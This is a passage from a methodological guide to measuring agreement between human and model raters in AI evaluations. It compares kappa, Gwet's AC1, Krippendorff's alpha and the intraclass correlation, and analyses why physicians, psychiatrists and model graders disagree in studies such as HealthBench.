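The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1 because kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different Pe. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, explain where this Pe comes from.

Gwet supposes that raters are certain about some outputs and flip a fair coin for the rest. Chance agreement then means that the two ratings match and at least one of them was a coin flip. A coin flip matches the other rating half the time, so Pe is half the probability that at least one rater was guessing. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings divide. If *p* is the overall share of "met", the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*). An even split counts as a sign of guessing, and a lopsided one as a sign of certainty. For the table:

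Pe = 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.22

AC1 = (0.85 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22) = 0.81

AC1 works with two or more raters, unordered categories and missing ratings. A related coefficient, AC2, gives partial credit on ordered scales.

### Ordered scales and numerical scores

On an ordered scale, two raters who choose "partly met" and "fully met" disagree less than two who choose "not met" and "fully met". Weighted kappa therefore gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. It defines chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, and it also requires two raters who have both rated every output.

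Suppose the two raters had divided their "met" ratings into partly and fully met:

| | Rater 2: not met | Rater 2: partly | Rater 2: fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: not met | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Rater 1: partly | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Rater 1: fully | 0 | 10 | 50 |

Without weights, kappa is 0.36. On a three-point scale, *linear* weights give half credit to ratings one category apart, so the 35 near misses count as 17.5 agreements. Raw agreement rises from 0.65 to 0.825, chance agreement rises from 0.45 to 0.65, and kappa becomes 0.50. *Quadratic* weights give near misses three-quarters credit, and kappa becomes 0.65.

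Merging categories also changes kappa. If "partly" counts as "met", the table is the original one and kappa is 0.31. If it counts as "not met", kappa is 0.58. *PolicyLLM* (2026) reduced five-point quality scores to "accept" (4 or 5) and "reject" before calculating kappa. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) reports that one pair of annotators had a kappa of 0.68 on a two-way judgement and 0.54 on a five-level scale.

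Weights make sense only if the categories run from worse to better. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters judged whether an output kept to the scope of the question and could mark it below or above target. Because these are opposite failures, the researchers warn that an ordered weighting does not strictly suit this scale.

For numerical scores, such as rubric totals out of 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. The simplest version is for outputs that each have *k* ratings from a changing set of raters:

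ICC = (B − W) ÷ (B + (k − 1) × W)

W is the variance among the ratings of one output, averaged over all the outputs. B is *k* times the variance of the outputs' average scores. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the original table has a B of 0.145 and a W of 0.075, so the ICC is 0.32, the same as alpha. The ICC has no explicit chance term, but it behaves similarly to kappa. If the outputs are all about equally good, B is small, and even minor differences between raters produce a low ICC.

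James lists six versions of the ICC, which can give very different values for the same scores. Suppose Rater 1 scores three outputs 60, 70 and 80, and Rater 2 scores them 70, 80 and 90. A version that measures consistency gives 1, because the raters put the outputs in the same order with the same gaps. A version that measures absolute agreement gives 0.67. Consistency is enough when the same people score every system, but the evaluator needs absolute agreement if different people score different systems.

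Agreement can be calculated for a single rating or for the average of several. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grade and an ICC of 0.802 for a panel's average grade, both calculated from the same grades. The ICC is the right figure if the analysis uses only panel averages, but it doesn't show that any one annotator was reliable.

### The same raw agreement in a balanced table

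Suppose the two raters judge another 100 replies, about half of which leave out the tablet limit. Both mark 43 replies "met" and 42 "not met", and they disagree on the other 15, split 8 and 7 as before. Raw agreement is still 0.85.

| Measure | Ratings it fits | What counts as chance | Lopsided table | Balanced table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any number of raters; categories | No correction | 0.85 | 0.85 |
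| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, none missing; unordered categories | Each rater keeps their own share of "met" | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, none missing; ordered categories | As for Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several raters, equal numbers per output; unordered categories | All ratings come from one pool | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more raters, some may be missing; any scale | Two draws from one pool | 0.32 | 0.70 |
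| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, some may be missing; unordered categories | Coin flips on uncertain outputs | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more raters; numbers | No chance term | 0.32 | 0.70 |

(With only two categories, weighted kappa is the same as Cohen's.)

Kappa differs because chance agreement is 0.78 in the first table, which is lopsided, and 0.50 in the second, which is balanced. Random ratings would produce 22 disagreements in the first and 50 in the second. The raters had 15 in each table, so they avoided less than a third of the expected disagreements in the first and 70% in the second.

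The "not met" ratings make the difference easier to see. In the lopsided table, one rater gave 12 of these and the other gave 13. Ten of the 25 were for the five outputs that both raters had failed, so when one rater says "not met", the other agrees 40% of the time. In the balanced table, the figure is 84 out of 99, or 85%. This is the same calculation as the F1 score for error spans, applied to the rarer category.

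### Is a low kappa a defect or a warning?

Statisticians disagree about how to interpret a low kappa when raters agree on most outputs. *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that Gwet thinks the fault is in kappa's formula for chance agreement. In the lopsided table, that formula puts chance agreement at 78 outputs out of 100, as if the raters had labelled every output without reading it. But a rater who has read a reply can see that it gives a tablet limit without guessing.

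Vach and Gerke reply that AC1's Pe has its own problem, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) is also the probability that two raters with the same share of "met" would *disagree* if they rated at random. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given observed agreement it rises as the ratings become more lopsided. If two people each mark 90% of outputs "met" at random, they will agree on 82%. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78.

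If two raters each mark 10 out of 100 outputs "not met" and never choose the same one, their raw agreement is 0.80, the lowest possible with those shares. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, even though the raters did not agree on a single failure.

Vach and Gerke also doubt the evidence that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measured bias against a true value defined within the model behind AC1. They link part of AC1's popularity to a case study that Gwet co-wrote with Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (2013), which applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorder.

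Both sides have a point, because the same two raters could have produced both the lopsided and the balanced table. Suppose each rater independently gets about 8% of replies wrong. If 5 of 100 replies really lack the tablet limit, the raters should both mark about 80 "met" and 5 "not met", and split on 15. If 50 replies lack it, they should agree on about 42 or 43 "met" and as many "not met", and again split on 15. Critics of kappa can fairly say that it drops from 0.70 for the balanced table to 0.31 for the lopsided one, although the raters are just as careful.

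But their ratings are much less useful in the first case, where only 5% of replies lack the limit. Only about 37% of a rater's "not met" ratings are right in that case, compared with about 92% when half the replies lack it. With an 8% error rate, a rater wrongly marks about 8 of every 95 good replies "not met", which is more than the 5 real failures. These false alarms also lower the measured pass rate from 95% to about 88%. An evaluator who uses these ratings to find dangerous replies should treat the kappa of 0.31 as a warning.

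A comparison in Rehman, Lu and colleagues' *ragR* (2026) supports this view. Two people and a model grader checked whether the retrieved passages supported 175 statements from AI answers about a policy brief. The two people agreed on 95.4% of the statements, with a kappa of 0.615, which implies that both rejected the same seven statements and split on eight others. The grader agreed with the people on 93.1% of statements, with an AC1 of 0.926, but its kappa was −0.01 because it seldom rejected the statements that they rejected. If lopsided ratings alone made kappa low, the human raters' kappa would have been near zero too. The grader's failure to find unsupported statements was therefore visible in its kappa but not in its AC1.

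Evaluators can also choose a balanced sample. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) checked a model grader on 50 outputs it had passed and 50 it had failed. People agreed with the grader on 91% of them, and kappa was 0.82. A balanced sample gives much better evidence about failures than a random one of the same size, but the kappa applies only to that mix of passes and failures. If failures made up only a tenth of the ratings and disagreement stayed at 9%, kappa would be about 0.50.

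### When there are only one or two failures

A low kappa is a useful warning only if the sample contains enough failures. In another of Rehman and colleagues' tests, the same two people checked 30 statements about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. One accepted all 30 and the other accepted 29. Raw agreement was 0.967 and AC1 was 0.966, but kappa was exactly 0.

When only one rater accepts every statement, kappa is always 0, because the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement. Here the formula for chance agreement gives 1 × 29/30 + 0 × 1/30 = 29/30, which is also the observed agreement. If the second rater had rejected 15 statements, both figures would have been 15/30.

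Three raters produced a similar result in Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues' *AMLworld-Compact* (2026). They judged 28 reasoning traces, in which language models had written out their reasoning while looking for money laundering. One criterion was whether a trace mentioned relevant features of the transactions. All three raters passed 27 of the traces on this criterion, and two of them passed the other. Since 83 of the 84 ratings were passes, the agreement expected by chance was 0.9765. Raw agreement was slightly lower, at 0.9762, so Fleiss' kappa was −0.01.

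The other three criteria in this small study each show a different way to misread a coefficient:

- On whether the trace named possible laundering patterns, all 84 ratings were passes. Kappa is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, even though nobody disagreed.
- On whether the trace cited structural signs of those patterns, kappa was 0.10. This looks much like −0.01, but the three raters passed 54%, 96% and 68% of the traces. The researcher in language processing failed traces that had reached an innocent verdict on an illicit transaction, while the two anti-money-laundering practitioners gave credit for the signs whatever the verdict. They were applying different rules.
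- On whether the conclusion was right, kappa was a perfect 1.00, because the study had replaced all three raters' scores with one computed by a program.

The counts show that the first criterion is fine, the third needs a clearer rule, and the last provides no evidence of whether humans agree. Anyone who saw only the four coefficients would probably worry about the first criterion and trust the last.

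### "Moderate" and "substantial" are conventions

Many studies describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. Values from 0 to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a guide.

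Other sources use different cutoffs. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) starts "substantial" at 0.711. *Biases in the Blind Spot* uses the Landis and Koch scale alongside a rule that values above 0.67 are good enough for research conclusions, so a kappa of 0.65 would be "substantial" but too low to support such conclusions. Krippendorff's usual advice for alpha is to rely on values of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80.

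The words also don't show the effect of lopsided ratings. In the example with an 8% error rate, the same two people would have "fair" agreement on one set of replies and "substantial" agreement on the other. Applying the scale to AC1 is worse, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. Agreement in the lopsided table would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should use the scale for AC1.

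The level of agreement required should depend on the decision. An evaluator needs higher agreement on a disputed criterion that can move a reply's score by 44 points, as in the pharmacist's rubric, than on one that moves it by 3.

### Putting an interval around the coefficient

Like the error rate from an audit, a coefficient from 100 outputs is only an estimate. For Fleiss' kappa, software often calculates the margin of error with a formula that Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, shows to be invalid for this purpose. The bootstrap is a simple alternative that works for any of the coefficients:

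1. Draw 100 outputs at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all the ratings of each output together.
2. Calculate the coefficient for this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps a few thousand times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest is a 95% interval.

The interval for kappa is roughly 0.03 to 0.56 for the lopsided table and 0.56 to 0.84 for the balanced one. The first interval is almost twice as wide because kappa there depends mainly on the 20 outputs that at least one rater failed. An evaluator who reported only "kappa 0.31" would hide that the data are consistent with anything from almost no agreement beyond chance to a respectable level.

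If the data include several outputs for each task, or several criteria for each output, step 1 should draw whole tasks. Ratings of the same task tend to be similar, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of failures. In the money-laundering study, only one of the 28 traces had a dissenting rating on the first criterion. About 36% of bootstrap samples would leave out that trace, and kappa would be undefined in all of them, so a confidence interval isn't worth reporting in such a case.

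The interval also treats the raters as fixed, so it estimates how much kappa would change with other outputs but not with other raters. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* roughly checks the effect of individual raters by recalculating alpha with each annotator left out in turn. Alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single annotator was responsible for the result.

### Before adjudication, and one criterion at a time

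Evaluators need to calculate agreement from the ratings that people made independently. If the two raters settled their 15 disputed outputs through discussion, raw agreement and kappa would both become 1, but those figures would not show that another pair of raters would agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports coefficients calculated from two annotators' ratings before they discussed their differences and reached consensus.

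Combining criteria can inflate kappa just as badly. Suppose 90% of replies meet one criterion and 10% meet another, and two raters mark both at random in those proportions. On each criterion they agree 82% of the time, as chance predicts, so each kappa is 0. But if an evaluator pools the two sets of ratings, half of the ratings are "met", chance agreement falls to 0.50, and kappa rises to (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. The increase reflects only the raters' knowledge of which criterion is usually met, not any ability to tell which replies meet it.

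A single figure can also hide large differences between criteria. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports a separate kappa for each of six scores, ranging from −0.01 to 0.81. The six kappas average about 0.51, but only one of them is close to that value. The lowest is for a score on which 97% of the ratings were identical, so it reflects lopsided ratings more than disagreement between raters.

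Separate agreement figures for each criterion are hard to produce when every task has its own rubric. Specialists judged only three outputs on each ProfBench criterion, far too few for a kappa. The ProfBench figure of 0.912 therefore had to combine many criteria, and some of it may reflect raters knowing which criteria outputs usually meet. Evaluators can group criteria by kind and difficulty and give a figure for each group.

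*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between instructors who graded students' research proposals and the students' reviews of one another's work. Two instructors graded each item on 36 or 24 criteria, which the researchers sorted into groups. For the reviews, average agreement with partial credit was 0.89, but average alpha was only 0.13. On several criteria more than 90% of the grades were the same, so Zyska and colleagues consider the agreement figure, which is not corrected for chance, the most informative.

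The study's results for separate groups of criteria suggest using both uncorrected agreement and alpha. For the criteria on whether a review explained what was good or bad about a proposal ("feed back"), agreement was 0.86 and alpha 0.04. For the criteria on the proposal's goals ("feed up"), agreement was 0.81 and alpha 0.43. Someone who looked only at uncorrected agreement would revise the second group before the first, even though the instructors were much better at telling reviews apart on the second. On the methodology of the proposals, agreement was only 0.62 and alpha 0.18, so lopsided grades can't be the whole explanation for the low alpha there.

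### Raters can agree and still be wrong

None of the coefficients in this section compares ratings with the correct answer. If someone had copied the tablet limit into the criterion as six instead of eight, two careful raters would both fail every reply that gave the NHS limit, and their kappa could be close to 1. Finding such errors requires an outside standard, such as known-answer checks or rechecking the source.

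### What to report

- **The counts.** For two raters, print the whole table. For more, give the number of outputs with each pattern of ratings, along with how many raters there were and how many judged each output.
- **Raw agreement and a named coefficient.** Alpha is a sensible default because it allows for missing ratings. AC1 can appear next to kappa or alpha but shouldn't replace them. State any weights, merged categories or version of the ICC, and choose them before looking at the results.
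- **Agreement on the rarer category.** "When one rater marked a failure, the other agreed 40% of the time" tells most readers more than a kappa of 0.31.
- **A 95% interval**, with a note of whether the bootstrap drew outputs or whole tasks. If the coefficient is undefined or depends on one or two ratings, say so and give the counts instead.
- **Separate figures** for each criterion, or for groups of similar criteria.
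- **The stage at which people made the ratings.** Use those from before any discussion, and say how many changed afterwards.
- **How the sample was chosen**, especially if it contains more failures than ordinary use would produce.
- **Accuracy on known-answer checks**, as separate evidence that the raters were right.

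## Finding out why raters disagree

A kappa of 0.31 shows that two raters often disagree, but not what to do about it. The evaluator might need to retrain a rater, rewrite a criterion, add a fact to the prompt or accept that people see the matter differently. The right choice depends on the cause of the disagreement, and each cause produces a different pattern in the ratings.

### Eight causes and the evidence for each

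| Cause | Example from the headache task | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater misses the eight-tablet limit, which the reply states plainly | The rater fails known-answer checks, or corrects the rating on a second look |
| Differing severity | One rater wants every point spelled out | This rater marks the same outputs lower than others do, by a similar amount nearly everywhere |
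| Vague criterion | "Gives a suitable warning" | Disputes cluster on that criterion across many outputs, and raters' reasons cite different readings |
| Missing context | The user doesn't say when they took the first dose | Disputes cluster on that prompt and become rarer when raters learn the missing fact |
| Borderline output | "A couple more hours" | Raters agree about other outputs on the same criterion |
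| Differing expertise or values | One rater thinks a chatbot should always send people to a pharmacist, and another finds that unhelpful | The difference survives a second look, and the reasons show different knowledge or priorities |
| Forced choice | A rater finds both "met" and "not met" reasonable | The rater selects both when the form allows it |
| Inconsistency | A rater is strict on Monday and lenient on Friday | The rater changes some ratings when the same outputs come round again |

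Vague criteria and missing context are easy to confuse because both leave raters to fill in missing information. Guerdan and colleagues call missing context *ambiguity* and imprecise definitions *vagueness*. An evaluator fixes ambiguity by changing the task and vagueness by changing the rubric.

To see where disputes cluster, the evaluator needs a *crossed design*, in which the same raters judge the same outputs on the same criteria. If Rater 1 passes 80% of outputs and Rater 2 passes 60%, Rater 2 may be stricter or may have received worse outputs. If both judged the same outputs, the difference means that Rater 2 is stricter. Crossing everything requires many ratings (600 for six raters, 20 outputs and five criteria), but an evaluator can cross a small part of the data and assign the rest as the budget allows.

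Raters' written reasons are the quickest way to find a vague criterion. For example, they would show that two raters had read "the right length" of a guide cane differently. They are weaker evidence of what raters value, because raters can make up reasons after choosing.

Having raters judge the same items twice shows how much of the disagreement between them comes from each rater's own inconsistency. The best-known evidence comes from pathology. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. When the biopsy showed atypia, a borderline condition between harmless and cancerous, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Pathologists in a related study matched the reference diagnosis on 75% of all biopsies but only 48% of those with atypia.

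Disagreement can also come from the combination of a criterion and an output. The criterion "Tells the person to wait until 4 pm" seems clear when a reply says "4 pm", and becomes vague only when a reply says "a couple more hours". In such cases raters don't generally disagree about either the criterion or the output, so an evaluator who looks for a bad criterion or a bad output won't find one.

### Splitting the variation into components

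Suppose two raters score three replies out of 10. The table gives two possible versions of Rater 2.

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2, first version | Rater 2, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Both versions of Rater 2 score two points lower than Rater 1 on average. In the first version, the gap is two points on every reply, so severity explains all the disagreement. Adding two points to each of Rater 2's scores removes it. In the second version, the gaps are two, four and zero, and after the same correction the raters still disagree about whether B or C is better.

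A variance-components model makes this separation for large tables and several sources at once. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater effect + criterion effect + output effect + residual

The model estimates the variance of each kind of effect. If the effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings, so each component can be given as a percentage of the total. A rater component of 10% would mean that differences in how severely raters score overall account for a tenth of the variance.

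The *residual* is all the variation in scores that the model has no term for. In the model above, it combines a rater's particular dislike of one reply with scoring mistakes and the effects of a bad morning. If the evaluator leaves out the output effect, the residual also includes real differences in quality between outputs. A large residual is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which terms the model includes.

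### What the HealthBench ratings show

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model of this kind to the 60,896 HealthBench ratings, which OpenAI collected to test model graders against people. Each rating records whether one of 186 physicians thought an output met a criterion. A case is one output paired with one criterion.

The 34 criteria in this dataset each apply to many conversations, whereas most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one. They include whether a reply asks for missing context or refers an emergency to a doctor. Physicians marked 77.0% of the pairs "met" and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Of the cases, 94.1% had exactly two physician raters, and no physician rated the same case twice.

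With "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, the model was:

rating = average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |
| Total | 0.1807 | 100% |

Taking the square roots of the variances gives standard deviations of 0.066 for physicians and 0.17 for criteria. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average would therefore mark about seven fewer pairs in 100 as met. The same calculation for a criterion that is harder to meet than average gives 17 fewer in 100. How strict a physician is overall thus matters little in this dataset. Leaving out the ratings of seven physicians with unusual rating patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

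The criterion share reflects how often outputs meet each criterion, not how often physicians disagree about it. Physicians can agree perfectly on both an easy criterion and a hard one, even if the two have very different pass rates. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method, so a small group of badly written criteria was not causing most of the disagreement.

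They describe the 81.8% residual in terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book on inconsistent judgement by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They call it a combination of *pattern noise*, individual physicians' reactions to particular cases, and *occasion noise*, variation in the same physician from one occasion to another. This overstates how much the physicians disagreed, because the model has no term for the case. If two physicians both pass a good output and both fail a bad one on the same criterion, the difference between the outputs goes into the residual even though the physicians agreed each time.

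The published disagreement rate is enough to estimate how much of the variance in ratings lies within cases. The variance between two ratings of a case is 0 when they match and 0.5 when one is 1 and the other is 0. Two physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases, so the average variance within a case is 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11. The other 0.07 of the total variance must come from differences between cases. Differences between criteria account for 0.029 of that, which leaves about 0.042 for differences between outputs, including the prompts they answer.

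| Component | Approximate variance | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' general severity | 0.004 | 2% |
| Criteria | 0.029 | 16% |
| Outputs and prompts, on the same criterion | 0.042 | 23% |
| Other disagreement between physicians on the same case | 0.106 | 58% |

More than a quarter of the residual therefore reflects something physicians agree about. Disagreement is still the largest component, and its share of the variance is larger within a typical criterion than in the total. Without the differences between criteria, the variance is about 0.152. Only 28% of that comes from differences between outputs, so one physician's rating on one criterion is weak evidence about an output.

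The physician component can be small even when physicians apply different standards, because a physician who is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about everything else may have average severity overall. Borgohain and Mariathas mention trying a model with a term for how each physician applies each criterion. This term accounted for about half of what had been the criterion component, or roughly 8% of the total, which is three times the share for general severity. In the table above, this would raise the share for outputs by about 8 points and leave about 50% for the last row.

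No one knows how much of that remainder comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas guess from the pathology result that it could be 20% to 40%. Physicians would then have to change their minds on about 6% to 12% of cases if they rated them again, which is plausible and would be easy to check. If 20 physicians each re-rated 50 cases after a few weeks, the 1,000 pairs of ratings would show whether the figure is closer to 6% or 12%.

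### Which cases physicians dispute

For 711 of the prompts, which account for 8,526 cases, other physicians had already recorded by consensus what kind of uncertainty the prompt involved.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the prompt lacked information, but genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply should state that the evidence is divided, and that a particular reply does so. But if the prompt leaves out the patient's age, one doctor may picture a child and the other an adult. A separate set of labels gave a similar result, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases when the prompt gave too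 little context and 25.8% when it gave enough.

Borgohain and Mariathas play down the finding because the uncertainty labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. That figure measures how well the labels predict whether raters will disagree on a particular case, and individual yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict. The practical effect could be much larger. If disagreement in the last row of the table fell to the level of the other two rows, about three in ten of the disputes in this subset would disappear.

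That calculation assumes that missing information causes the disputes, which the comparison can't show. Prompts that lack information may also have had different criteria, such as whether the reply asks the right question. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, those on seeking context had the most disagreement (30.0%) and those on expressing uncertainty had the least (19.2%). A better test would give a random half of the raters a short description of the user and compare how often raters within each half disagreed about the same outputs.

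Borderline outputs seem to be another cause. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" ratings and found that physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases where this share was below half, but on only 1.9% where it was above 94%. They conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad outputs and split on those in between. But the measure is partly circular, since two physicians who disagree automatically produce a share of 50%. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the case's own ratings, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The group below half also mixes clearly bad outputs with less bad ones, so the two percentages are weaker evidence of agreement on clearly bad outputs than on good ones.

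Other explanations did worse:

- **The wording of criteria.** Criteria that call for a value judgement had somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. Three AI models had sorted the criteria, and their own agreement was modest (Fleiss' kappa about 0.43).
- **The medical field.** Physicians split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. No two specialties differed reliably after a correction for the number of comparisons.
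- **The text itself.** A program that used features such as length ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Programs that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

The last result is a problem for anyone who wants to send only the difficult cases to extra raters, because nobody can yet identify those cases in advance. Whether they can be predicted may depend on the kind of work. In one earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, a program predicted disagreement about eye scans with a success rate of 78% on the same measure.

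### Psychiatrists with different standards

The HealthBench physicians differed little in general severity, but such differences can be the main source of disagreement when a few people use broad scales. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented mental-health messages. Four AI models had each answered 90 messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. After a 90-minute practice session together, the psychiatrists worked separately and rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

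The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every quality. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's rating ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, so differences between the replies accounted for less than a third of the variation in ratings. They agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply explains the limits of what an AI can do. Psychiatrist A's average rating for this quality was 3.8, while Psychiatrist C's was 2.1.

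C gave 92% of all the replies a 2 for boundaries. If C's ratings had been unrelated to A's, C would therefore have given a 2 to about 92% of the replies that A rated 4. The actual figure was 96%, or 163 of 170. This high percentage reflects C's severe and nearly constant ratings rather than a tendency to dislike the replies A liked.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues read as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A steady difference in severity can also make alpha negative. Suppose psychiatrist A gives every reply a 4 and psychiatrist C gives every reply a 2. They disagree on every reply, but two ratings drawn at random from the pool differ only about half the time, because both may come from the same psychiatrist. Observed disagreement therefore exceeds chance disagreement, and alpha is negative even though neither psychiatrist's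 scores depend on the reply.

The interviews after the rating explain the gap better than the coefficients do. C gave a high mark only if a reply explicitly "reminded the user that they were AI" and not a professional, reasoning that a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Each psychiatrist applied a clear rule, but the scale did not specify which rule to use.

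Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. They are probably right that A and C want different things from a chatbot, but better measurement could still remove much of the disagreement in the ratings. An evaluator could replace the boundaries scale with two criteria, "says that it is an AI and not a professional" and "suggests professional help". A and C would surely agree on whether most replies meet each one. They would still disagree about how much each should count, but that dispute would be visible in the weights, and the evaluator could decide it openly.

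The psychiatrists also described different priorities. A's first concern was whether anything could hurt someone, B's was whether the person would feel encouraged to seek help, and C's was whether the advice suited the person's culture. These accounts fit some of the ratings, but three people can't show how common each outlook is, and all three gave their explanations after they had finished rating. Some of the supporting evidence is also unclear. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores for potential harm (4.7 and 4.8) as proof that C was consistently strict, but they also state that 5 is the best score on every scale, which would mean that C saw less harm than the others did.

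Missing context mattered here, as it did in HealthBench. Psychiatrist B explained that a rater has to imagine the person who receives a reply, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." Raters disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. Their ratings of these replies were on average about 0.60 points from each reply's mean, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The difference between the suicide and attention deficit replies is statistically reliable but much smaller than the 1.7-point gap between Psychiatrists A and C on boundaries.

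The scales may have hidden some of what the psychiatrists thought. Their ratings of a harm's severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, so they hardly distinguished between the two. B's ratings for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A's. B may have based many ratings on an overall impression, which is known as the halo effect.

### Disagreement because some graders are wrong

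Unlike in the psychiatrists' case, somebody can often look up the right rating, which shows whether a disagreement is a difference of opinion or a mistake. In *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 2,880 Arabic answers from 0 to 5, and people reviewed their disagreements. The highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart on 561 answers (19%).

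The reviewers found that Claude Haiku 4.5 graded much more harshly than the other two graders. It gave the lowest score in 81% of these disputes, whereas graders of equal severity would each do so about a third of the time. It averaged 2.6 on the disputed answers, while the other two averaged 3.7 and 3.8.

But some of the disputes had a right answer. The most common problem was that graders rewarded wrong answers or penalised correct ones on tasks that needed exact mathematical or logical checking. Sometimes a grader's score contradicted its own written explanation. The graders disagreed on 38.2% of answers to logical reasoning tasks but on only 7.3% of answers to questions about a supplied text, where they could look up the answer in the text.

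An evaluator who saw only the scores might raise the strict grader's marks to correct for its severity. If that grader was the only one to notice an error in a proof, the correction would make the result worse. The same can happen with human raters who lack the expertise to check an answer. Known-answer checks can show whether a strict rater is harsh or better informed, provided that they include errors that are hard to spot as well as obvious ones.

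Some disputes arose because graders gave different weight to the instruction to use only Arabic. In 63 of the disputed answers, the model under test had included reasoning in Chinese or Japanese, and some graders excused this if the final answer was right. A separate criterion for language would have let the graders agree on both the language and the final answer.

### Do background and culture explain disagreement?

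Knowing how much disagreement comes from who the raters are would help evaluators recruit a suitable mix. The evidence that raters' backgrounds matter is stronger for judgements of safety and offensiveness than for judgements of professional work. According to Jafari and colleagues, demographic characteristics systematically predicted much of the disagreement in DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings for conversations with AI. Guerdan and colleagues note that whether a remark counts as toxic can depend on cultural context.

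The studies above give little evidence on whether raters' backgrounds explain their disagreements in professional judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians who rated cases in their own specialty were no more or less likely to disagree than others. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had rated, so they could have missed a real effect. Among the psychiatrists, C thought most about culture and gave the lowest marks, but C also differed from A and B in other ways. With only one psychiatrist from each background, we can't tell whether a difference is cultural or personal. All three had also trained in the United States.

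Testing whether raters' backgrounds affect their disagreement requires several raters from each group and a crossed design. Suppose two raters from the same group disagree on 20% of outputs and two from different groups disagree on 30%. Background would then matter, though most of the disagreement would exist without it. If both figures were 25%, recruiting a more varied panel would not change the ratings much, though it might still be fair to the people the system serves. The evaluator should also check whether the groups differ on everything or only on certain criteria, because a difference on a few criteria can almost vanish in an average, as with C's strictness about boundaries.

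### Raters who would accept more than one answer

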